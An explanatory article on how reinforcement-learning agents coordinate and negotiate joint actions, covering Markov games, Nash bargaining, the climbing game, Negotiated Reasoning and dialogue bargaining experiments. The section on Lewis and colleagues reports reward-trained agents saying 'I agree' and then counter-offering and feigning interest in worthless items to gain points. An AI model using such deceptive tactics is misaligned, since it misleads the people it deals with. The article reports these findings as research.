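# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to negotiate and agree on joint actions

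## What does it mean for learning agents to agree on a joint action?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents may control warehouse robots that fetch goods from the same shelves, or buy and sell on behalf of different owners. They often do better if they agree beforehand on what each will do. For example, the robots can keep out of each other's way, and a buyer and a seller can find a price that leaves both better off. Researchers have trained agents to reach such agreements by exchanging offers, invented symbols or English sentences.

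In the basic loop, a single agent observes its environment and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, and is now usually a neural network. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The agent tries actions without being told which one is correct, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

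This picture allows only one learner. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman pointed out that other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed replacing it with the Markov game, a model from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step all the agents act, and their combined actions form the joint action. The current state and the joint action together determine how likely each next state is and what reward each agent receives. Every agent tries to maximise its own sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Three robots with six possible actions each have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions, and no robot can choose the joint action alone.

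Littman's experiment with a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid shows how much an agent's success depends on the other player. One policy, trained against an opponent that moved at random, won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, 26.1% against a simple hand-built player, and none against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Negotiation needs rewards that coincide at least in part, but Littman's two players had exactly opposed rewards, so they had nothing to agree about. He noted that this restriction leaves out cooperation.

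### Coordinating, dividing, trusting

Agents have a reason to agree when some joint action is better for all of them than the one they would reach by choosing separately. Three distinct problems can prevent agreement, depending on the case.

In a pure coordination problem, the agents share a goal but each must act without knowing what the other will do. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each can keep left or right. Both receive 10 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. Neither can gain by misleading the other, so one message would be enough to coordinate them if the receiver can interpret it.

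Dividing a gain is harder, because the agents' interests conflict. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) study tasks that no agent can do alone and whose reward the team has to divide. They compare the agents to the founders of a company, who all want it to succeed but would each like a larger share of the profit. An agent may gain by holding out for a larger share or by hiding what it values, but if every agent holds out, no team forms and none of them gets a reward.

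Trust becomes a problem when agents agree on a deal first and carry it out later. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. The two could easily agree to cooperate, since both would do better than if they both defected. But once they have agreed, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

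Diplomacy, a board game for seven players on a map of Europe, poses all of these problems at once. Players negotiate before each round, then all move simultaneously. Allies have to find moves that fit together, share the conquests and rely on promises that the rules do not enforce. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports that a player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions per turn, far too many to find a good joint plan by exhaustive search.

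### Protocols, contracts and cheap talk

The definition of a Markov game does not include agreement, so the designers of an experiment have to add it. They usually first let the agents send messages, which are actions that other agents can observe but that do not by themselves change the state of the world. Then they write a protocol, a set of rules for who may propose what, who may accept, and what counts as an agreement.

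The protocol alone can shift bargaining power. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents took turns proposing how to split a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Either agent could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, and both received zero if the turns ran out. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the first mover could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, which its partner had to accept or receive nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore drew the limit at random, between four and ten turns.

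Kramár and colleagues treat an agreement between two agents as a contract that restricts which of its legal actions each agent may take. The tightest contract leaves each agent a single action, which fixes both agents' parts of the joint action. A peace pact is looser and only rules out attacks. A contract is binding if the environment enforces it by making the excluded actions unavailable. If it is not binding, the agents can still take those actions, and the contract is only a statement about what they will do.

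Cheap talk consists of messages that are not binding, cannot be verified and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Cao and colleagues gave their agents both a binding channel and a cheap-talk channel. An accepted proposal took effect automatically, while the strings of arbitrary symbols that agents could also send had no built-in connection to what the sender then proposed. When the environment carries out every deal, agents' keeping their deals is no evidence that they would do so by choice.

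### A book, a hat and a ball

Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide a book, a hat and a ball. A values them at 6, 3 and 1, and B values them at 2, 3 and 5. If the agents fail to agree, both get 0, and this outcome, (0, 0), is called the disagreement point. There are eight ways to hand out the items.

| A receives | A's score | B's score | Sum | Product | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
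| everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | yes |
| book and hat | 9 | 5 | 14 | 45 | yes |
| book and ball | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | no |
| book | 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 | yes |
| hat and ball | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | no |
| hat | 3 | 7 | 10 | 21 | no |
| ball | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | no |
| nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | yes |

A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal gives one agent more without giving another agent less. The deal (7, 3) is not Pareto-optimal, because both agents do better under (9, 5). The four Pareto-optimal deals are (10, 0), (9, 5), (6, 8) and (0, 10). A Pareto-optimal deal need not be fair, since one agent takes everything in (10, 0) and (0, 10).

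Comparing total scores narrows the options to (9, 5) and (6, 8), which both add up to 14. A prosocial agent, trained on the sum of its own and its partner's reward, would have no reason to favour either. Self-interested agents, each trained only on its own reward, would have to bargain over which to choose, because A does better under (9, 5) and B under (6, 8).

The economist's classic answer comes from Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*. If a deal pays the parties x and y, and they would receive d and e without one, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

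(x − d) × (y − e)

among the deals from which neither party loses. With d = e = 0 the products of the two middle deals are 45 and 48, so the solution is (6, 8). Nash derived the formula from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement ought to meet. Kramár and colleagues, who build it into their Diplomacy agents, list Pareto-optimality, equal treatment of parties in symmetrical positions, and independence from the units in which each party's gains are measured. That last property sets the product apart from the sum. If all of B's values double, the products become 90 and 96 and the same deal wins, while the sums, which had been equal, become 19 and 22.

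The disagreement point can change which deal the Nash solution selects. Suppose A can take another offer worth 2 points if its talks with B fail. The product is now 7 × 5 = 35 for (9, 5) and 4 × 8 = 32 for (6, 8), so the Nash solution switches to (9, 5), the deal A wanted, although neither agent's preferences for books or balls have changed. Such outside offers are normal when there are more than two agents. Kramár and colleagues point out that it is a mistake to equate disagreement with having no contract, since either side may sign with somebody else.

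Nash's theory also fits indivisible items imperfectly. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) sets out the classical problem with a convex set of possible payoffs, which means that any mixture of two feasible deals is feasible too. A hat can't be divided, but the agents could draw lots. If they choose (9, 5) with probability one third and (6, 8) with probability two thirds, each expects 7 points, and the product rises to 49. Most protocols for learning agents offer no lottery, so the Nash solution is the listed deal with the highest product.

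A further obstacle is that agents in the experiments commonly see only their own values, not both columns of the table. Neither A nor B could compute the product, and each has to work out from the other's offers and messages what the other wants.

### How to score a negotiation

Experimenters mostly report four numbers. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. An agent's own score is its average reward, either over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero, or only over those that succeeded. The joint score is the sum of both agents' rewards, often given as a fraction of the largest possible sum, which is 14 in the example of the book, the hat and the ball. The fourth number is the share of deals that are Pareto-optimal.

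The agreement rate is the easiest of these to misread, because an agent that accepts everything always agrees. Suppose A accepts everything and B asks for all three items. The agreement rate is 100%. The share of deals that are Pareto-optimal is also 100%, because (0, 10) is Pareto-optimal, and the joint score is 10 out of 14, or 71%. Only A's own score of 0 shows the failure.

Trained agents show a milder form of the same thing. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found in *Deal or No Deal?* that a model trained only to imitate human item-division dialogues compromised too readily. It reached a deal with people in 76.5% of cases and averaged 6.2 points out of 10 on those deals. Their most demanding model reached a deal in only 57.2% of cases but averaged 8.0 points on those deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the two models average 4.7 and 4.6 points, so which one negotiates better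 depends on how much harm a failed negotiation does.

Joint scores also need a baseline. Tossing a coin for each of the three items yields 10 points on average, again 71% of the maximum. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, pairs of self-interested agents with every communication channel closed still reached 77% of the best possible joint reward. A joint score of three quarters of the maximum is therefore not evidence of compromise in a game like this, since agents get about that much without exchanging any information.

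### Negotiators written by hand

Negotiating programs are much older than these experiments. Work on Diplomacy goes back to the 1980s, and Kramár and colleagues describe most of it as hand-crafted protocols and systems of rules that fell far behind human players. Tan (2019), in *Agent Madoff*, gives a good idea of what such a program looks like from the inside. Madoff was an entry for a 2017 competition in which players could not break their promises. Suppose that another player asks Madoff to move an army into a province where some third power has a unit. The program accepts with probability

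0.3 × h + 0.7 × n

where h is a record of that third power's past conduct, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and n is 0.8 if the province is worth more than the army's present plan and 0.2 if it is not. With a neutral record of 0.5, the probability is 0.71 for an attractive province and 0.29 for an unattractive one.

Tan chose all of these weights himself, and the program does not change them with experience. The formula also appears to contain an error. Tan calls h "hostility", but it rises when a power supports Madoff and falls when a power attacks, so as printed the formula makes the program more willing to attack a friend than an enemy. A learning agent with the same habit would at least receive less reward if the habit made it lose games. Bachrach and colleagues object more generally that such programs are tailored to one protocol, and that someone has to rewrite them by hand when the protocol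 changes. Their own agents learn from rewards which offers succeed, and the same training method works under different protocols.

However, systems often combine learned and hand-written parts. The Diplomacy agents of Kramár and colleagues use networks trained by reinforcement learning to choose moves and estimate their chances of winning. The researchers then froze those networks and wrote the negotiating procedure themselves, including the step that ranks possible contracts by the Nash product. Any balance in the agents' deals therefore comes from a rule their designers wrote. Bachrach and colleagues gave their agents no such rule, so when the agents' rewards came out close to the Shapley value, a standard of fair division for groups, that was a result of learning.

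## Why do agents with the same goal still miss the best joint action?

Agents that share every reward have nothing to bargain over, yet they often settle on a joint action that is worse for all of them than another available one. This happens because they learn at the same time. Each agent judges its actions by results that also depend on what its partners tried, so an action that is excellent when its partners choose the right actions can look terrible when they choose others.

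In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner ignores its partner. It keeps one estimate Q(a) for each of its own actions, and after playing action a and receiving reward r it moves that estimate part of the way towards r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ × (r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. A joint-action learner also observes its partner's actions and keeps a separate estimate for every joint action. To choose a move, it counts how often the partner has played each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and works out the expected reward of each of its own actions. Both kinds of learner favour actions with high estimates but sometimes try others, less often as training goes on.

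The extra information helped joint-action learners only a little. In a game with a reward of 10 if two agents chose matching actions and 0 otherwise, both independent and joint-action learners soon learned to match, with joint-action learners only somewhat quicker. Claus and Boutilier explain that a joint-action learner averages its value estimates for joint actions over its beliefs about its partner, which gives much the same number that an independent learner reaches directly.

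### The climbing game

Matching is easy when a mismatch carries no penalty, but Claus and Boutilier's climbing game penalizes mistakes heavily. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward in the cell where their choices meet. The last column gives each row's average, which is B's expected reward while A still acts at random.

| | A: first | A: second | A: third | B's average |
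|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: first | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B: second | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| B: third | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose their first action, but B's first action has the lowest average payoff of its three. A's average payoffs are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so A also comes to prefer its third action, and the pair initially earns 5.

While A keeps playing its third action, B learns that its own second action yields a reward of 6. A then learns that its second action yields 7 against B's second, and the pair stops there. To reach 11, both agents would have to switch to their first actions at the same moment, because if only one does, both receive −30. Game theorists call a joint action from which no agent can gain by changing alone a Nash equilibrium, and the climbing game has two, with rewards of 7 and 11.

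Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely end in some equilibrium if they keep trying every action but explore less and less often. Their result doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. The decline in exploration that lets them settle also makes them less and less likely to leave a poor equilibrium.

A joint-action learner may have the payoff of 11 in its table and still not choose the action that could earn it. Suppose B believes that A will play its first action with probability p and its second action otherwise. B's first action is then worth 11p − 30(1 − p), while its third is worth 0 for certain. The first action is better only if p is above 30/41, or about 73%. Past play is unlikely to raise B's belief that far, since A would have to keep playing its first action, losing 30 points each time. A message from A announcing the switch could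 raise it at once, as with the two robots in the corridor. Claus and Boutilier mention communication as one way to choose between equilibria, although their own agents learned only from repeated play.

### Being lenient with a partner

Researchers call this failure relative over-generalisation. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's part in the worse one earns a higher average reward across the actions its partners might take. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, credit Wiegand with the idea and picture the rewards as a landscape with a low, wide hill and a high, narrow one, where a partner who is still exploring lands on the wide hill more often. They add that the bias favours robust solutions, which in some problems matter more than the best possible one. The third action in the climbing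 game is robust because it never leads to a loss.

Their remedy is for agents to ignore most low rewards early in training, when a partner's mistakes cause many of them, and to ignore fewer of them later. If B judged its actions by their best result instead of their average, it would rate them 11, 7 and 5 and rank them correctly. Panait and colleagues tried this with an evolutionary algorithm on a landscape with peaks of 950 and 1,050. When the algorithm tested each candidate action with a single partner action, the final pairs averaged 960, close to the lower peak. Keeping the best result from ten tests raised the average to 1,042, and starting with ten tests and later dropping to two raised it to 1,047.

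Optimistic agents, which rate each action by its best possible outcome, can fail when several joint actions are equally good. Claus and Boutilier tested such agents in a game with two joint actions worth 10 each, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty for mixing up the two best. The agents did badly because they ignored which of the two best joint actions their partner was likely to aim for. Agents that weighted the best outcome by the probability that their partner would play its part reached one of the two best joint actions every time.

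Agents that use neural networks can still miss the best joint action. In the climbing game, the best possible total over 25 rounds is 275, or 11 points a round. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic training rule reached this total, while three other methods scored 175, 175 and 150, or 7, 7 and 6 points a round. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test and notes that many algorithms fail to settle on the best joint action.

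### Revising tentative actions before acting

A different approach lets agents adjust to each other before any of them acts. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this in the preprint *Negotiated Reasoning*, and a three-page version by Sheng and colleagues (2025) appeared at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. The researchers distinguish over-generalisation in agents' beliefs during training from over-generalisation in their actions afterwards.

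Perceived over-generalisation occurs when an agent plans around a wrong model of its partners. Its best plan under that model is further from the optimal joint policy than its best plan would be if it knew how its partners act under that policy. B has this problem when it assumes A acts at random.

Executed over-generalisation occurs when the team would earn more if an agent knew what the others were about to do. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices differ. Even if both know the ideal plan of playing (0, 1) half of the time and (1, 0) the other half, they may each sample their own action from it independently. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the agents choose the same action half of the time.

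In Negotiated Reasoning, the agents start with a set of candidate joint actions. In every round, each agent adjusts its own part of each candidate after seeing the corresponding parts of the agents it listens to. These adjustments move the candidates towards joint actions of higher value and push them apart, so that they cover all the good joint actions instead of crowding around one. The agents have agreed when further rounds change nothing.

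The agents listen to one another in a fixed order, so they can settle on actions one after another. Agent 1 listens to nobody, agent 2 listens to agent 1, agent 3 listens to both, and so on. This order helps in the climbing game. If B adapts to whatever A tentatively chooses, A's three actions lead to payoffs of 11, 7 and 6, so A has good reason to pick the first.

Sheng and colleagues prove that agents are free of perceived over-generalisation if their negotiated joint actions converge to the optimal joint policy, which comes close to restating the definition. To rule out executed over-generalisation as well, the agents must gradually remove the randomness from their policies, and each must carry out its part of the same tentative joint action. The most substantial theorem is that, with the nested order of listening, repeatedly evaluating the joint policy and improving it through negotiation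 leads to the optimal one.

These proofs cover an idealised procedure with an accurate model of the environment and as many rounds of negotiation as necessary. For their experiments, Sheng and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the result of many rounds in a single pass. When the agents act, each draws random numbers and passes them to the agents that listen to it, whose networks can take the sender's likely action into account. No agent makes an offer or can refuse one. The designers supplied the order and the rule for revising actions, and the agents learned from reward how valuable joint actions are and how to produce good ones.

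In the main test, called Max of Three, three agents each pick a number between −10 and 10. The shared reward has a broad peak worth 0 and a narrower one worth 10, and the researchers made the better peak harder to find by shrinking its width. In Particle Gather, four agents steer two particles, one agent for each direction of movement. All four receive 5 if both particles reach a landmark together, −2 if only one does, and 0 otherwise.

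The comparison methods differ mainly in how they treat partners. MADDPG infers partners' behaviour from what they did before, while PR2 assumes they will respond as well as possible to the agent's action. ROMMEO, from *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (2019), learns a model of the partner and was first tested on the climbing game. MASQL derives partners' behaviour from the values of joint actions, and the lenient method gives less weight to early failures.

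| Method | Max of Three, width 3 | Width 2 | Width 1.5 | Particle Gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated Reasoning | 9.60 | 9.64 | 9.71 | 4.76 |
| Lenient learning | 9.54 | 1.63 | −0.07 | −0.75 |
| MASQL | 8.92 | −0.58 | −0.34 | −0.54 |
| ROMMEO | 6.14 | 1.59 | −0.59 | −0.87 |
| PR2 | 4.76 | −0.64 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| MADDPG | 2.08 | −0.66 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

At the greatest width, lenient learning does about as well as Negotiated Reasoning, since the difference of 0.06 is well within the reported spread. At the smallest width, every other method ends near the peak worth 0. In Particle Gather, the agents that scored 0.00 had learned to stay away from the landmark.

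Another experiment gives weaker support. It had two reward peaks worth 10 each, and only the negotiating agents' joint policy covered both. Sheng and colleagues count this as avoiding perceived over-generalisation, but a team that always goes to one of the two peaks earns just as much. An agent can therefore suffer from perceived over-generalisation, as they define it, without reducing its team's reward.

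Sheng and colleagues also removed only the listening from their method. The agents got stuck in the poorer region of Max of Three, whereas agents that all listened to one another found the better peak. Receiving some information about the others' coming actions seems to be what matters.

### Can a network represent the best joint action?

Negotiated Reasoning depends on a network that estimates the value of any joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A common shortcut is to write the value as a sum of smaller functions, each depending on the actions of only a few agents. In the simplest version, each function depends on one agent's action, so the estimate for the climbing game is f(A's action) + g(B's action).

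No sum of separate values for A's and B's actions can match the rewards in the climbing game. If B plays its first action, A gains 41 points by playing its first action instead of its second, but if B plays its second action, the same change loses A 37 points. A sum would have to give the change the same value in both cases. The sum with the smallest average squared error over all nine cells gives the best joint action a value of −9.2 and the pair of third actions a value of 8.8, although that pair's actual reward is 5. Agents that relied on these estimates would choose the safe pair of third actions even after seeing every cell many times.

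Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested networks that combine values for larger groups of agents in single-round games. They trained the networks on 100,000 randomly drawn joint actions and their rewards, then compared the learned values with the true ones. Drawing the actions at random prevented the agents' own habits from keeping good joint actions out of the training data.

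One of the games, a climbing game, had six agents with three actions each, which gives 729 joint actions. The team earned 6 if everyone chose the first action, 3 if nobody did, and 0 otherwise. Independent learners ranked about 726 of the joint actions correctly and still missed the best one. The only structure that found it had a function for every pair of agents, trained together so that their sum predicted the reward. Functions for every group of three had a lower average error but missed the best joint action, probably because a better fit for hundreds of joint actions can outweigh a large error on one. A single network with a separate output for each joint action also failed in the training time allowed.

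Even the pairwise structure failed in games that required tighter coordination. In one, six agents earned a reward only if exactly one of them sent a telegram. Estimates built from groups of two or three wrongly put the case in which nobody sends one among the best joint actions, because each agent had usually seen rewards when it stayed silent and another agent sent the telegram. Only functions covering five of the six agents, trained together, corrected the mistake, and groups that large lose most of the benefit of splitting up the problem. The pairwise structure did much better when less coordination was needed. It ranked all 8,192 cases correctly in a problem where firefighters had to coordinate only with colleagues who could reach the same houses.

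### When the reward is not shared

The guarantees of Negotiated Reasoning assume a single reward for the whole team. This shared reward defines "the optimal joint policy" and means that an agent that improves its own part also helps everyone else. With separate rewards, there may be no joint action that all agents rank first. A and B favoured different ways to divide the book, the hat and the ball, and a proof of convergence to the optimum doesn't establish which division they should choose. The designers could restore a common goal by having the agents maximise the sum of their rewards, but self-interested agents would have no reason to adopt it.

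Revising tentative actions can even leave both agents worse off. If the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma tentatively plan to cooperate, each will switch to defecting when its turn comes. Neither will then revise again, so they meet Negotiated Reasoning's test for agreement, although both would have done better by cooperating.

Information also becomes harder to trust, because an agent with its own interests may announce one tentative action and carry out another. Castellini and colleagues limited their study to shared rewards for a related reason. They saw little sense in putting agents with opposed or mixed interests into the same building block, because such agents may gain nothing from sharing what they know.

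## What did experiments on negotiating dialogue agents find?

Agents with different interests can try to agree on a joint action through conversation, as people do. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, trained small neural networks to bargain in English. Reward training made the networks much stronger against the simulated partner they practised with, but it also caused them to miss many deals with people. Later experiments found the same problem and traced much of it to the simulated partner.

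### The task and the human dialogues

The task is a larger version of dividing the book, the hat and the ball. Two negotiators see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the three types, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each negotiator. Some items have value for both, so they cannot both get 10. They exchange messages until one marks that they have agreed. Each then separately states the deal, and both score zero if their statements differ. After ten turns they may give up, which also leaves both with zero.

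Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play this game. They collected 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. The workers agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate these dialogues. Given one negotiator's values and the conversation so far, the network estimates the probability of each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the words that people wrote. A separate part of the network takes the finished conversation as input and outputs the deal. The network learned to predict both speakers' words, so it can also continue a conversation by generating both sides.

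### Training for reward

An agent that imitates people copies their compromises whether or not they pay off. To make it pursue points, Lewis and colleagues trained it further with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. After each practice negotiation, the method changes the network's weights θ:

θ ← θ + α × Σₜ γ^(T−t) × (r − μ) × ∇ log p(xₜ)

The sum runs over the words xₜ that the agent wrote, and p(xₜ) is the probability that the network gave to each. ∇ log p(xₜ) is the change in the network's weights that makes that word more likely, and α sets the size of the step. r is the agent's score in this negotiation, and μ is its average score so far. A better-than-average score makes all of the agent's words more likely, and a worse one makes them less likely. T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95, so later words count for more. If the average is 5.5 and the agent scores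 8, the multiplier is 2.5 for its last word and about 1.5 for a word ten places earlier. If the talks fail, the agent scores 0 and the multiplier for its last word is −5.5.

The agent practiced against a copy of the imitation model. The researchers kept this copy fixed because the agents' messages moved away from human language when both sides learned. They also made one imitation update after every four reward updates, which helped keep the agent's English close to that of the workers. The agent could learn only what worked against this one partner, which never adapted to resist its tactics.

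### Planning with dialogue rollouts

Dialogue rollouts change how the agent picks its next message without changing the network's weights. Before each turn, the network generates ten candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates five complete continuations of the conversation, generating both sides' messages, and calculates the agent's final score in each. It multiplies each score by the probability it assigns to the final deal, since the agents earn nothing if they state different deals. The agent then sends the candidate with the highest average weighted score.

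This kind of planning corrects a bias in the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so accepting is often the most likely message even when a counter-offer would earn more.

The method's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated replies match those of real partners. Suppose an agent can accept a deal worth 6 points or hold out for one worth 8, and will get nothing if its partner refuses. Holding out is better only if the partner gives in more than 75% of the time. If simulated partners give in 80% of the time but people do so only 60% of the time, holding out will appear to be worth 6.4 points when it is really worth 4.8.

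### More points from the model, fewer deals with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on combinations of items and values that were not in the networks' training data. The scores in the table count failed negotiations as zero and list the agent's points first. The human partners believed they were talking to other people.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Agreement | Score against people | Agreement | Pareto-optimal deals with people |
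|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The agent that used both reward training and rollouts beat the imitation model by 8.3 to 4.2 and almost always reached a deal. It also scored slightly higher than its human partners, but more than two in five of those negotiations ended without a deal. Rollouts without reward training gave the best average score against people, while reward training without rollouts lowered the score from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues claim that reward-trained agents outperformed imitation in negotiations with humans, but this is so only for negotiations that ended in a deal, where the reward-trained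 agents scored 6.4 without rollouts and 8.0 with them, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model.

In successful deals, the agent and human also had a higher combined score when the agent used both methods, averaging 15.1 points compared with 13.8 when it only imitated. Selection may explain some of that gain. If a stubborn agent reaches agreement mainly when the two sides want different items, its deals will have high combined scores even if it is no better at finding good deals.

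The agents' stubbornness also explains why some negotiations ended without a deal. Dialogues with people lasted an average of 7.2 turns for the agent with both methods and 5.3 for the imitation model. The reward-seeking agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. Many people walked away with nothing rather than give in. Some agents also annoyed their partners by saying "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. Others pretended to want worthless items.

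Stubbornness sometimes worked, as in one dialogue where the agent valued only the book and the hat, kept asking for both, and got its full 10 points while its human partner took the balls for 6. The simulated partner made such outcomes look more common than they were. Both methods relied on a simulated partner. Reward training used it for practice, and rollouts used the network's predictions of what a partner would say.

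### Separating the move from its wording

An agent that keeps repeating a demand may have learned that conceding does not increase its reward, or reward training may have damaged its English. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system that helps to tell these explanations apart.

The system has three parts. Hand-written rules translate each incoming message into a simple move, such as a proposal to pay $150. A network then chooses the next move from fewer than ten kinds and fills in the price or the items. Finally, the system finds a message that a person used for a similar move in a similar context and inserts the new details. Training with rewards adjusts only the choice of move, so it cannot make the sentences worse.

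He and colleagues also trained agents that produce their messages word by word, and tested both kinds by having them play the game of books, hats and balls with people. These people rated how reasonably human their partner's behaviour was, from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Own score | Partner's score | Agreement | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.5 | 5.3 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Imitation, words | 4.7 | 5.0 | 70% | 3.8 |
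| Imitation, moves | 5.2 | 5.0 | 67% | 3.2 |
| Imitation, moves, with hand-written rules | 5.2 | 5.2 | 72% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded for own score, words | 2.9 | 1.8 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Rewarded for own score, moves | 3.3 | 2.3 | 38% | 2.8 |
| Rewarded for equal scores, words | 5.7 | 5.9 | 79% | 3.2 |
| Rewarded for equal scores, moves | 4.2 | 5.4 | 77% | 3.5 |

Among the agents rewarded for their own score, separating moves from words raised the rating from 1.7 to 2.8 but the agreement rate only from 33% to 38%. The agents still refused to compromise even though they now used sentences that people had written, so bad English was not the main reason the talks failed. He et al. partly blamed their simulated partner, which often gave in when an agent insisted for a few turns, whereas people became annoyed.

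The agreement rates that He and colleagues found are far below the 67.3% that Lewis and colleagues found after reward training alone. One likely reason is that He and colleagues left out the imitation updates between reward updates, so nothing kept the agents' behaviour close to that of humans.

The agent with hand-written rules got the best ratings of any program. It estimated what its partner valued, and when the two disagreed, it gave up the item with the lowest value to itself relative to its partner and asked for one that its partner did not seem to want. Its designers programmed it to compromise this way, whereas the word-by-word agent rewarded for equal scores learned to make acceptable offers. That agent earned almost twice as many points for itself as the one rewarded only for its own score.

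The researchers repeated the test on a more realistic task, haggling over second-hand goods from the website Craigslist, for which they had collected 6,682 human dialogues. An agent earned 1 for its target price, 0 for a price halfway between the two sides' targets, and −1 for no deal. After reward training, the agent that chose moves got its full target price in every deal it reached with people, but it reached a deal in only 22% of negotiations. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, its average reward was −0.56, lower than the roughly −0.11 for the same system trained by imitation alone.

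### Changing the partner or the reward

Designers can give such an agent a partner that is harder to exploit, or a reward that makes exploitation less attractive. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, using the game and network design of Lewis and colleagues.

They argue that the imitation model is too agreeable because about 80% of the dialogues it learned from ended in a deal. In one of their examples, the hat was worth 7 points to the imitation model, each of three balls was worth 1, and the books were worth nothing. It accepted a deal that gave it only the books, so it scored 0 while the reward-trained agent scored 8. When two copies of the reward-trained agent negotiated with each other, each kept repeating its demand and they never agreed.

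To vary the reward, Chawla and colleagues borrowed a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. If an agent scores x and its partner scores y, its reward is

x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

The number a sets how much reward the agent loses for being behind, and b sets how much it loses for being ahead. The agent is selfish when both are 0. When both are 0.75, which the researchers call fair, the reward becomes x − 0.75 × |x − y|.

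Researchers trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against each of three fixed partners: the imitation model, a selfish agent and a fair agent. The selfish and fair partners had already trained against the imitation model. A negotiation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides scored zero. Each of the six agents then negotiated with roughly 100 people. The scores below count failures as zero.

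| Training reward | Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

Replacing the imitation model with a selfish partner cut a selfish agent's failures from 19.8% to 9.7%. The reward was the same in both cases, so this is the clearest evidence that the simulated partner caused a large part of the failures. Unlike a fair partner, a selfish one probably taught the agent to make concessions, because it did not give in and the agent often earned nothing during training until it conceded.

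Chawla and colleagues judge the selfish agent with the selfish partner to be the best of the six, mostly because its human partners earned more than those of the other selfish agents. The differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant. In one negotiation, a person opened by asking for the only book. The agent first demanded the book and the ball, but then settled for the ball and two of the three hats. It scored 7 and the person scored 10.

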